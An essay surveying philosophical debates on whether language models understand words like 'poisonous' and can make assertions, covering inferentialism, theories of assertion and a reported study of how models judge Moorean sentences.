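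Hyper-inferentialism is the less popular of the two, and an example shows why. Suppose someone learned all the right inferences with "red" and "green", but called ripe tomatoes green when she first gained her sight. We would say that she was wrong about their colour. A hyper-inferentialist can agree, because the woman herself accepts the sentence "Ripe tomatoes are red". He can say that she understands "red" but does not yet recognise the colour when she sees it. This is reasonable if she has just gained her sight, but less convincing if she goes on calling ripe tomatoes green for years and sees no problem.

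Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, think that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which explains how a model can produce such humanlike sentences. But written words are only one part of language use, so the statistics of a body of text reflect only part of meaning.

For "This mushroom is poisonous", the missing part seems to matter less than for "red". People who understand the word "poisonous" have usually never seen a poison at work. They mostly know what follows from it, such as that eating the thing can make someone ill, that it shouldn't go in the stew, and that a small dose may do less harm than a large one. All of this is in the text. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that models that also accept photographs could fit strong inferentialism.

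Sambrotta replies to proposals like Simonelli's that even if concepts don't require feeling or perception, they may still require some accountability. The two disagree about whether mastering an expression's inferential role is enough to have the concept. Simonelli thinks it is, while Sambrotta thinks a speaker must also have a standing among other speakers, with commitments of her own. But the silent boy who took the mushroom out of the basket seemed to understand his sister's claim because of what he could infer from it. It is hard to see why he would also need such a standing to understand the claim, though a speaker may well need one to *make* it.

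Brandom's *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* gives some support to Simonelli's separation of understanding from feeling. Functionalism is the view that terms such as "belief" classify a state by its role in a larger system, as "valve" classifies a part, whether steel or flesh, by its role in controlling a fluid. Brandom finds this view more promising for understanding than for pain or sensations of red. But he would want a belief's role to include commitments and entitlements, so he isn't endorsing the claim that chatbots understand.

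### Where the theory fits the machine

Arai and Tsugawa set aside whether a model is a responsible speaker and compare Brandom's theory with how the models work. The theory fits the models best on material inference. Older programs needed a general rule, such as "Whatever is an apple is a fruit", and the logic to apply it. A language model learns to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" from many examples of people doing so, and nobody programs either the rule or the logic into it.

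An old objection by Fodor and Lepore is that, if inferences determine meaning, someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous seems to mean something by "brown cow" that comes neither from "brown" nor from "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, with no label marking which is true by definition. They think this is a second way in which models fit Brandom's theory, which doesn't depend on a sharp line between claims that are true by definition and other claims.

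They go on to claim that the model has no way of telling the two kinds of sentence apart, which doesn't follow. People write about gentle brown cows, and about what would calm a dangerous one. They hardly ever write about married bachelors except as a joke or an example. A model could learn this difference from unlabelled text. In Sellars's terms, it would have learned something about which inferences would still hold if the circumstances changed.

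Arai and Tsugawa also imagine replacing every occurrence of "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably come to state this. A child raised by people who kept telling her this as a joke would state it too, until she saw an apple. The example shows how heavily a text-only model depends on people for its entries into language, but it is little evidence of whether the model can reason with what people have told it.

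Brandom's account fits networks poorly in another respect. It starts with whole claims, which people can accept, reject or use as premises. A network operates on lists of numbers, and no item on these lists is obviously a claim. Some philosophers conclude that we should stop looking for propositions in such systems, while others are developing methods for finding them. This may not matter much for inferential mastery, since Ben keeps the mushroom out of the stew even though nobody has found propositions by looking at his neurons.

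In the same paper, Arai and Tsugawa suggest, more speculatively, that some parts of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, might help to explain how a model handles incompatible claims, such as that one apple is red and that it is green. These parts copy or suppress words that occurred earlier in the text. But suppressing the word "green" isn't the same as ruling out the claim that the apple is green, because "The apple is not green" also contains the word and is compatible with the apple's being red.

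In *LLMs are “in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it”*, Belshaw reports that the philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a position between Simonelli's and Sambrotta's. The quoted phrase fits a chess program fairly well. Its opponents can call its moves legal, clever or disastrous, and they can lose to it, though it may have no notion of wanting to win. Anna can likewise use her chatbot's answer as a premise, look for evidence against it, and find that it contradicts an earlier answer. The answer has a place in the game of giving reasons even if the chatbot doesn't commit itself to anything by producing it. A system that is in the game in this way could have a great deal of inferential mastery or very little, just as a chess program can play well or badly.

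### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people have a shorter argument for the third premise. They reason that because developers trained the model to predict tokens, it must have learned the statistics of tokens and can't know anything else.

This is the redescription fallacy again. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly makes the same objection to calling models pattern-matchers. Someone whose only aim is to guess the questions in a chemistry exam may find that the best method is to learn chemistry, or that studying last year's paper is enough. We can't tell from her aim alone which she did.

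Arithmetic rules out the crudest version of pattern matching, in which a model has simply stored what follows what. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of twenty tokens, while a training text of ten trillion tokens has only about 10¹³ positions. Most reasonably long prompts are new to the model, so it can't look up their continuations. It must have some way of treating new strings like old ones, though that way might still be shallow.

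Researchers have found some general mechanisms of this kind. One is the *induction head*, a part of the network that makes B more probable after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Suppose Anna invents a Professor Brindlewock and describes him to her chatbot. When the word "Professor" next comes up, an induction head can raise the probability of "Brindlewock", although the name never appeared in the training text. So training on prediction can produce a procedure that works on new text, in addition to a record of the training text. Copying a name is much simpler than seeing that a poisonous mushroom can't go in the stew, but it shows that "knows only token statistics" doesn't follow from "trained to predict tokens".

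The evidence about inference is more direct. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, distinguishes the inferential side of competence with words from the referential side, which connects words with things. It cites models' skill with definitions, paraphrases, summaries and tests of what follows from what as evidence of inferential competence, and treats referential competence as more controversial. *Six misconceptions* likewise credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, though not with humanlike understanding based on experience. New questions can address the fair worry that a model does well on a particular test because it met similar ones in training.

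Another reply comes from *knowledge-first epistemology*, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). On this view, knowing something can't be broken down into believing it plus further conditions. The sceptic argues that a model has only correlations, and that no number of correlations adds up to knowledge. If knowledge isn't made up of simpler parts, this argument can't show that the model lacks it, or that Ben does. But the reply only removes an argument against the model. Williamson counts knowing as a state of mind, and a sceptic will ask for some reason to think that a model has states of mind.

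In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss "debunking arguments" against the idea that models have minds. The argument from prediction seems to be one, since it is meant to explain away impressive answers by describing how they were produced. To succeed, it must show that this explanation leaves nothing for understanding to explain. Dummett's Martian, who can predict every chess move without knowing what a legal move is, shows that this can happen. But if the Martian could also tell illegal moves from merely unusual ones, and correct a beginner's mistakes in positions nobody had played before, it would be much harder to maintain that he knew only what players tend to do.

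For a language model, the most informative cases are therefore those in which what people usually say differs from what follows. According to an old folk belief, a silver spoon turns black in a pot of poisonous mushrooms. If a model knows only what people tend to write, it should endorse this test wherever the folklore is more common than the correction. If it has some mastery of "poisonous", it should be able to use what it has learned about poisons and silver to work out that a clean spoon doesn't show the stew is safe, even when no one has written the question in that form before.

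## Can a language model assert anything?

A chatbot that reasoned well about silver spoons would have some mastery of "poisonous", but it might still not be telling Anna anything when it produced "This mushroom is poisonous." If it makes no claim, the question of whether it has agent's knowledge of making one doesn't arise.

There is a good case that language models do make claims. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking questions, giving recommendations and writing stories. When people complain that a model has "hallucinated", they assume that it presented something *as* a fact. They don't complain about a false sentence in a story they asked for. Chatbots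 also behave much as people do after making a claim. They usually defend it when challenged, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and take it back when someone shows that it's wrong.

Williams and Bayne think this argument needs an answer, though it isn't a proof. They say few theorists have accepted its conclusion, while Almotahari says many authors have. Most of the dispute is about what else a speaker needs in order to assert something.

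### Meaning something by one's words

The most radical objection comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*:

1. What a sentence means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have the right intentions or attitudes.
3. So what they produce has no meaning.

If this is right, a chatbot can't assert that a mushroom is poisonous, because its words don't put forward any proposition.

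To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention settled what she said, even though another interpretation was more natural. They think the point applies to all words, because a speaker's intention also settles which language or dialect she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. But Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, since she has no reason to think they will recognise what she intends.

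Suppose Anna asks her chatbot what to do about a bat in her window, and it tells her to turn off the light and not to touch the bat with bare hands. If she explains that it's her brother's cricket bat, the advice changes. So something settles which kind of bat the advice is about, though it may only be Anna's question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a meaning in this way. If Sita overhears a man mention a bat and repeats his remark without knowing which kind he meant, her word means whatever his did. They think this is rare among people, but it might be normal for a chatbot, which is nearly always replying to someone. They deny that such deference can replace intentions in general, and Anna's question indeed can't fix the meaning of every new word in the reply.

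Other philosophers defend the second premise by denying that a model is an agent. Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann (2024) among those who hold that speech acts require intentions and that chatbots can't form any. They illustrate the requirement with ants that happen to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants assert nothing, partly because they aren't trying to say anything.

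But if someone wrote "No, it isn't" underneath, the ants wouldn't trace a defence or a correction, whereas a chatbot's later sentences do depend on its earlier ones and on other people's objections. This difference makes the ants a poor guide to chatbots, though it doesn't prove that chatbots have intentions. Whether a model has states that function as intentions to say something is partly an empirical question.

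### Thinking about the hearer's mind

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, takes no position on whether models can form intentions. He argues that they can't form intentions *about mental states*:

1. A system that learns only from statistical data can't understand causes.
2. To understand beliefs and desires is to know what causes them and what they cause.
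3. So language models don't understand beliefs or desires.
4. To assert something, a speaker must intend to affect a hearer's beliefs, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention.
5. So language models can't assert anything.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen explains it with church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836. In the month after a church prayed for rain, the chance of a wet day was 71% higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records don't think that the prayers worked. In that region, a long drought tended to end in rain, and it also led people to pray. In Pearl's notation, if the economists are right,

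P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

The first expression is the probability of rain given that the church has prayed. The second, with "do," is the probability of rain if someone made the church pray regardless of the weather. The records fit both explanations, so a learner can't tell from them which is right unless she already makes some assumptions about causes.

Unlike these records, a language model's training text contains people's conclusions about causes and their reports of experiments, probably including some on whether prayer brings rain. Pearl accepts that a machine could reason about causes if people gave it a causal model, and a sentence such as "Drought makes people pray" expresses part of a causal model in words. Tiehen could reply that the language model learns only how often people write such sentences, but his argument would then rely on the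 third premise of the sceptical argument, so it couldn't also support that premise. Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because the language model's own answers affect the scores it gets, so it isn't learning only from a record of what others did. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial, and he is mainly interested in what follows if it's true.

The fourth premise has a problem too. The suspect in Rumfitt's example told the police that he hadn't planned the bombing, though he saw no chance of convincing them even that he was sincere. Tiehen doesn't insist on one exact definition of assertion, so he could weaken the premise to say that a speaker must have *some* thought about the hearer's mind. But young children make claims before most of them can pass the standard tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. If a simpler grasp of other minds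 is enough for a three-year-old to make a claim, it might be enough for a model too.

Models do fairly well on those tests. Tiehen argues that they use a different mechanism than people do. He may be right, but he would also have to show that asserting requires the human mechanism and not just the ability.

### Having something to lose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion from normative ones, which treat norms as essential to the practice. On a normative account, a speaker with the right intentions might still not be asserting anything if nobody could hold her to the norms.

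Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for assertion. A speaker must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, which is roughly the function of being true or informative. The speaker must also be open to sanctions from those it deals with. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition, because its sentences have at most the function of being probable. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition, but Butlin and Viebahn think it fails the second.

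Williams and Bayne's notion of a sanction has three parts. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their assessments, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Anna can easily keep track of how often her chatbot is wrong about mushrooms. Raters' judgements shape the model in post-training, so it may be sensitive to assessments of its credibility in a way. But the chatbot doesn't seem to be worse off if Anna stops trusting it.

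Butlin and Viebahn defend the last requirement with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its credibility and it responds to them, but it doesn't assert that the room is at 15 degrees. They suggest this is because it lacks interests, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

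The thermometer lacks more than interests, so this example can't show whether interests matter. A thermometer also can't give a reason for its reading, see that 15 degrees is too cold for the tomatoes, or distinguish a reading from a guess. We would have to consider something that can do all this but has nothing to lose. A chatbot comes close to fitting that description, so our confidence about the thermometer doesn't carry over to chatbots.

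The requirement also seems to wrongly exclude some people. Suppose a dying woman who has no family and no longer cares what anyone thinks of her tells a nurse that the key is under the mat. Losing credibility could hardly harm her now, but she has certainly told him where the key is. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she still has interests of some kind. She does, but they don't seem to be what makes her remark an assertion.

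Almotahari asks for something more demanding than openness to sanctions, namely respect for the hearer. His complaint that models can't be cooperative speakers is part of a longer argument:

1. A cooperative speaker has respect for her hearer, in the sense that she is disposed to give the hearer's aims their proper weight in deciding what to say.
2. Present-day models are incapable of this respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers.
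3. To assert is to use an ability to pass on knowledge in the way people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
4. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
5. So present-day models can't assert.

Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who present the opposing view with an airport announcement. If an employee who announces a gate change over the loudspeaker makes an assertion, they ask, why doesn't a computer that makes the same announcement? The passengers seem to learn about the gate in the same way. An opponent might call what the computer does "quasi-assertion" and say that the difference doesn't matter. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion passes on knowledge without respect for the hearer, it works more like an animal's signal than like a person giving her word. If it involves something like respect, we would owe the computer respect in return.

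He thinks we plainly don't. Anna would owe Ben an explanation if she walked off while he was in the middle of a sentence, but she owes her chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is replying.

But Anna can also close a book mid-sentence without wronging its author, who has certainly made assertions and may have thought carefully about what her readers needed. Almotahari could reply that the duty to return respect arises only in joint activities, and that reading isn't one. In that case, the closed tab may show only that chatting with a model isn't a joint activity either. Or it may show that nobody can wrong a model, which could be true even if the model gives proper weight to Anna's aims. Almotahari rules out this last possibility by making it essential to the respect he has in mind that others ought to return it.

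Almotahari also acknowledges that he uses "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes the statements of very young children. A four-year-old who says that the soup is hot can know that she is making a claim, so agent's knowledge doesn't seem to require assertion in this sense.

*The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, assumes that models assert and criticises them for doing it badly. For example, a model with no access to anyone's calendar may state that a meeting is at three o'clock, and so present itself as being in a position to know. If Butlin and Viebahn or Almotahari are right, the model has misled someone, as a stopped clock might, but hasn't broken any rule of assertion.

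### Hearers who keep the score

Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's idea of scorekeeping to conversations with models. In his view, only the human keeps score. Three conditions define this imbalance: the human alone decides whether a reply is correct, people alone are accountable for what follows from it, and the reply has no standing unless someone takes it up. On this view, asserting means undertaking a commitment within a practice of mutual assessment, so the model doesn't assert.

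If Anna writes that the mushroom has no cup and three messages later that it has one, her chatbot may well point out the contradiction. Fenoglio can accept this and still hold that models keep no score, because he thinks scorekeeping depends on having a *position* in a practice, where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements in ways that leave you worse off. He says that no evidence about behaviour could show that a system has such a position, and that a more capable model would only tempt more people to forget that it has none.

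This protects his view from experiments, but it raises the question of what gives anyone a position. If people could confer one on whatever they liked, they could turn thermometers into speakers by agreeing to blame them for wrong readings. That seems absurd, so something about the candidate must matter too, and an obvious possibility is its abilities. Other people's attitudes can't be all that matters in the opposite case either. Suppose villagers take a shipwrecked foreigner for a kind of talking animal and never hold her to anything she says. If she calls out that the ice is thin, she has still told them so. Fenoglio could reply that she has a position among her own people, and that no model has a position anywhere. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system a position.

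### Speaking for someone else

If a shop's chatbot tells Anna she can return her boots within thirty days, it's natural to say the *shop* has told her. Nickel proposed this *proxy* view in 2013, on which a machine's words can be genuine assertions but belong to the people or company behind it. Williams and Bayne recount his comparison with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes.

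This works well for the boots, because the shop has a returns policy and put the chatbot there to explain it. It works less well for Anna's mushroom, because nobody at the company that made her chatbot has seen the photograph or has any opinion about what it shows. Anna can't be making the assertion either, since she doesn't know the answer and is asking for it. Williams and Bayne object more generally that in a typical exchange with a chatbot, nobody plays the father's part.

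An ambassador can commit her government to a statement that no minister has considered, because she understands what the government wants and can judge what to say on its behalf. A defender of the proxy view could point to this example, but it raises questions about the chatbot's own understanding, and the proxy view was attractive because it seemed to avoid them.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025) raises a further problem. When Ben tells Anna something, he becomes responsible *to her*. If nobody is responsible to Anna in this way when her chatbot answers, the answer has no responsible speaker, and Löhr argues that the proxy view can't supply one. He thinks the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't speak and we are badly mistaken about what they produce, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

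Making companies liable for the harm their chatbots cause wouldn't close this gap. A company that sells a faulty thermometer may have to pay for a grower's ruined tomatoes, but it never asserted that the greenhouse was warm.

### Pretending and playing

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, but thinks they have meaning in a game of make-believe the user plays. His main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. Its DOCTOR role imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed and asking how it made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

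Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her instead to someone who cries at a play. If she had really believed she was talking to a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

People can also learn real facts through make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. According to Mallory, Anna similarly imagines that someone has told her the mushroom is poisonous, and if the system behind the words is reliable, she learns that it is.

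The imagining may not be needed. Suppose Anna reads a reply on a gardening website and finds out afterwards that a program wrote it. Mallory would say that she was mistaken at first and is now only pretending that someone told her. But she may go on trusting the reply as much as before, and for the same reason, that the site is usually right. Her trust seems to depend on the site's reliability and not on pretending.

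In *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024), the model itself plays the game. Frankish deliberately uses a generous theory of the mind, on which a system has a belief if supposing that it does is the only practicable way to predict its behaviour well. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wants to see where he married should go there. Frankish concludes that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, because we could predict these answers only by supposing that it did.

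He is much less generous about desires. The same theory tells us to credit a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a model has no needs. We make sense of a chess computer by supposing only that it wants to play chess. In the same way, Frankish argues, we can make sense of a model by supposing that it wants to play the "chat game", in which a good move is a reply that is cooperative by human standards. His argument then runs as follows:

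1. To assert, warn or advise, a speaker must want to communicate something.
2. We should credit a system only with the desires we need in order to predict what it does.
3. The desire to play the chat game is enough to predict what a model does.
4. So models don't assert, warn or advise.

This combination of rich beliefs and a single goal is unusual. A model that had it could understand that a mushroom is poisonous and never tell anyone.

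The weak point is the first premise. A quiz show contestant who says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv may care only about winning. She has no wish to inform the host, who already has the answer on a card. But she has committed herself to the claim, and if she is wrong, she has said something false. So a speaker can assert something as a move in a game, provided her answers in that game count as claims.

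The third premise was also more plausible for the systems Frankish discussed, which only exchanged text. He admits that we could interpret people as players of the chat game too if we ignored everything they do besides talking. If a model also runs programs or places orders, we have more behaviour to explain, and one desire may no longer be enough to predict it.

### A partial or a full speaker

A two-year-old who points at a cat and says "Doggie!" is doing more than making noises, but she can't give a reason for what she says or recognise a good objection to it. Williams and Bayne use the way children come to assert to argue that we need a category of *proto-assertion*, in which they place at least some chatbots. This classification would explain why the arguments for and against chatbot assertion are both so persuasive.

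However, children and chatbots fall short in nearly opposite ways. The toddler wants her father to look and minds when he doesn't, but she can't defend what she says, whereas a chatbot can defend what it says at length but doesn't seem to mind anything. Both may be borderline cases of assertion, but knowing that about one tells us little about the other.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, see no need for an intermediate category. In outline, their argument is:

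1. We can observe that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Abilities like these come as a connected whole, so a system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, goals and the rest.
3. So ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. A child may refuse to answer a question and burst into tears because her imaginary friend told her to, but nobody concludes that she has no thoughts. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hallucinations show that models can't assert, because an assertion can be false.

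Opponents of Cappelen and Dever will object to the first premise. People also said that ELIZA asked them questions, and Williams and Bayne see no serious reason to think that ELIZA could assert anything. Cappelen and Dever can answer that people lose this impression after a few more minutes with ELIZA, whereas longer use of ChatGPT tends to confirm it. That difference is real, but the evidence is then a long record of behaviour rather than a simple observation that ChatGPT answered a question. A critic can accept the whole record and still ask whether the behaviour is enough.

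Cappelen and Dever discuss eight features that critics say models lack, including wellbeing. In earlier work they suggested that existing theories of assertion are too closely tied to human beings. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to produce a less human-centred theory and show that it is better, and they doubt this will happen.

Others may ask someone who makes an assertion to answer for it, so whether a language model can assert anything depends a good deal on what "answer for it" means. Anna's chatbot can answer for what it says in the sense that, when she asks how it knows, it can give grounds or withdraw the claim. But if answering for a claim means facing consequences for being wrong, only people and companies can do that at present. Ordinary cases of assertion seem to require being able to give grounds or withdraw more than they require facing consequences. The dying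 woman will face no consequences if she is wrong about where the key is, but she could tell the nurse how she knows.

### Who would be speaking?

If a chatbot does assert something, it isn't obvious who or what asserts it, a question Frankish raises in a note. The speaker could be the abstract model, such as GPT-4, or a copy of it running on a server, or the short-lived activity of that copy in a single chat.

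The network is the most obvious candidate for the speaker, since it will still exist tomorrow if Anna has a complaint. But it generates replies for many people at the same time, and because a program samples those replies, it may call the same mushroom poisonous in one conversation and edible in another. If the network is the speaker, it is committed to both claims. When it takes back its claim in Anna's conversation, nothing changes in the other conversation.

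A single conversation is a more coherent speaker, since within it the system can defend or withdraw an earlier reply. But this speaker stops existing when Anna closes the tab, which is a serious problem for promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes the old principle that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what she promises, and applies it to agents built on language models, whose abilities depend on their deployment. A chatbot that can't start a conversation and writes "I'll check on you tomorrow" makes a defective promise at best. Assertions depend less on the future. If Ben had died right after telling Anna that the mushroom was poisonous, he would still have asserted it.

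The speaker could also be the assistant *character*, with its name and polite manner. Mallory notes that the character Siri has stayed the same while Apple has changed the software behind it. Shanahan also describes chatbots as playing roles, and illustrates this with a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. So it probably never had a particular object in mind, though a person playing honestly would have had one.

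Something similar could happen with the mushroom. If Anna generates the reply ten times and gets "poisonous" six times and "edible" four times, it is doubtful that the character meant to tell her anything. If she gets "poisonous" every time, that doubt is much weaker.

The assistant could be a character and still assert things, because people can make assertions while playing some roles. An actor who shouts that the castle is on fire asserts nothing to the audience, but a tired receptionist who acts cheerful all day still makes an assertion when she tells a patient that the dentist will be back at two. Anna treats her chatbot more like the receptionist than like the actor, since she throws the mushroom away.

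Of the three candidates for the speaker, the single conversation comes closest to doing what Ben does when he makes a claim and later withdraws it. If the conversation is the speaker, any knowledge it has as an agent would have to be in what the system carries from one word to the next within that conversation.

| View | What a speaker needs | Could better training supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions that fix what the words mean | Not more training on text alone |
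| Gubelmann | Agency, including intentions | Only if training can produce an agent |
| Tiehen | An understanding of other minds, and so of causes | Not from statistical data alone; builders could supply causal assumptions |
| Butlin and Viebahn | A descriptive function and openness to sanctions | The function, perhaps; sanctions also require interests |
| Almotahari | Respect for the hearer | Only if it made the model something that people could wrong |
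| Fenoglio | A position in a practice of mutual scorekeeping | No; new institutions might |
| Nickel | A person or company that is responsible for the words | No; it depends on who stands behind the system |
| Löhr | Responsibility to the hearer | No; people would have to broaden the notion of responsibility |
| Mallory | Communicative intentions and the following of conventions | Possibly, in future systems |
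| Frankish | A desire to communicate | Not just by improving the replies; the system would need needs of its own |
| Williams and Bayne | Less for proto-assertion than for full assertion | Some current chatbots already make proto-assertions |
| Cappelen and Dever | Nothing that ChatGPT lacks | It already has what it needs |

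## What models grasp of the rules of assertion

A system that couldn't distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it would be unlikely to count as making claims. Some sentences are useful for testing this ability because their only flaw is that nobody can sensibly assert them.

### Moore's paradox

Suppose Ben tells Anna, "This mushroom is poisonous, but I don't believe it is." Anna would probably think she had misheard. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such remarks are absurd even though they may well be true, and philosophers now call them *Moorean sentences*.

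If Ben says of a mushroom, "It's poisonous, but I don't believe that it is," the absurdity doesn't come from the content, which is true of many mushrooms. Anna can sensibly say, "It's poisonous, but Ben doesn't believe that it is," and next year Ben can say, "It was poisonous, but I didn't believe that it was." He can even sensibly use the present tense inside a longer sentence, such as "If this mushroom is poisonous and I don't believe that it is, I'm in danger." By contrast, changing the person or tense doesn't make a contradiction such as "It's poisonous and it isn't" sensible.

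So the trouble must come from asserting the sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Moore explained that someone who asserts a thing implies, without asserting, that she knows it. The first half of Ben's remark therefore implies something that the second half denies. If he were reading the words from a card, he would imply nothing about his own beliefs, and the conflict would disappear.

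### Four rules for asserting

Many philosophers think Moore's explanation reflects a rule, or *norm*, that governs assertion. They have four main candidates:

- The truth norm: assert only what is true.
- The belief norm: assert only what you believe.
- The justification norm: assert only what you have good enough grounds for.
- The knowledge norm: assert only what you know.

The knowledge norm explains why Ben's assertion is absurd. To obey it, he would have to know both that the mushroom is poisonous and that he doesn't believe it is. He can't know both, because knowing that the mushroom is poisonous requires believing it. The belief norm explains the absurdity nearly as well. It requires Ben to believe that the mushroom is poisonous, which makes the second half of his sentence false, so he could obey the norm only by being wrong about his own mind. The truth norm can't explain the absurdity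 by itself, since the sentence may be true, so its defenders add general principles of cooperative conversation.

The justification norm allows some Moorean sentences. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence supports evolution. Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks this is the right thing for Stella to say, though Stella doesn't believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *Assertion and Belief*. A woman on a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but she keeps stepping back and expecting the glass to give way. If she says, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", we can see what she means.

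Other cases favour the knowledge norm. Suppose a friend who hasn't seen the result of a huge lottery tells Anna, "Your ticket didn't win." The odds are overwhelmingly in his favour, but he doesn't seem entitled to say it. The knowledge norm explains this if he doesn't *know* that she has lost. But the norm also seems too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says, "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken the cat. She breaks both the knowledge norm and the truth norm, but it's hard to see what else she should have said. Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that she broke the rule but has a good excuse.

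Timothy Williamson, the norm's best-known defender, compares it to the rules of chess. He thinks mastering assertion involves implicitly grasping the norm. If so, a system with no grasp of it couldn't have mastered assertion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, the philosopher Peter Pagin finds the comparison unconvincing. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers have been making assertions all their lives and still can't agree on the rule. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that the disagreement is only about the general principle and that speakers agree about particular cases. Pagin's position seems stronger, because philosophers also disagree about the case of the woman with the stolen cat. Either way, competent speakers evidently don't need to be able to state the norm or settle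 every case, so it would be unfair to expect that of a language model.

### Robin and the side gate

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They tested twelve models: four sizes of Qwen3.5, four of K2-Horizon, three of Google's Gemma 4, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

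The researchers chose 200 simple propositions, such as that the side gate is closed, and made three sentences from each:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The researchers told the model that someone called Robin had made the statement and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often, and contradictions least often. People gave the same order in the study that the question came from. *Moore perspective-taking* (van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) likewise found, in six experiments with 600 people, that participants judged Moorean sentences more acceptable than contradictions. Haiku with reasoning was the exception among the models, probably because it rejected Moorean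 sentences too consistently for them to rank above contradictions. Reasoning made every model family stricter about Moorean sentences, but K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

A model might do this well just by having memorized that "but I don't believe that" is a bad way to end a sentence. So the researchers also tried three paraphrases, such as "but I don't think it is", and two versions with extra words in the middle, such as one in which Robin mentions that the back gate is closed too before she says what she doesn't believe. No family accepted the new versions more often than the original, though a few individual models did. K2 32B with reasoning accepted every paraphrase more often, and Gemma 31B and Haiku, without reasoning, accepted "I don't think it is" more often. That may be because people often use "I don't think it is" to mean "I think it isn't".

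The more interesting test used the same sentence but changed what the speaker was doing with it. A teacher asks each student to read aloud the line on a worksheet and then add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Because she is reading the first half aloud, she isn't vouching for it. In the comparison classroom, students only make a comment of their own.

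| Sentence | Change in acceptance when Robin reads aloud, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half on the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent sentence | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 points | +10 points |

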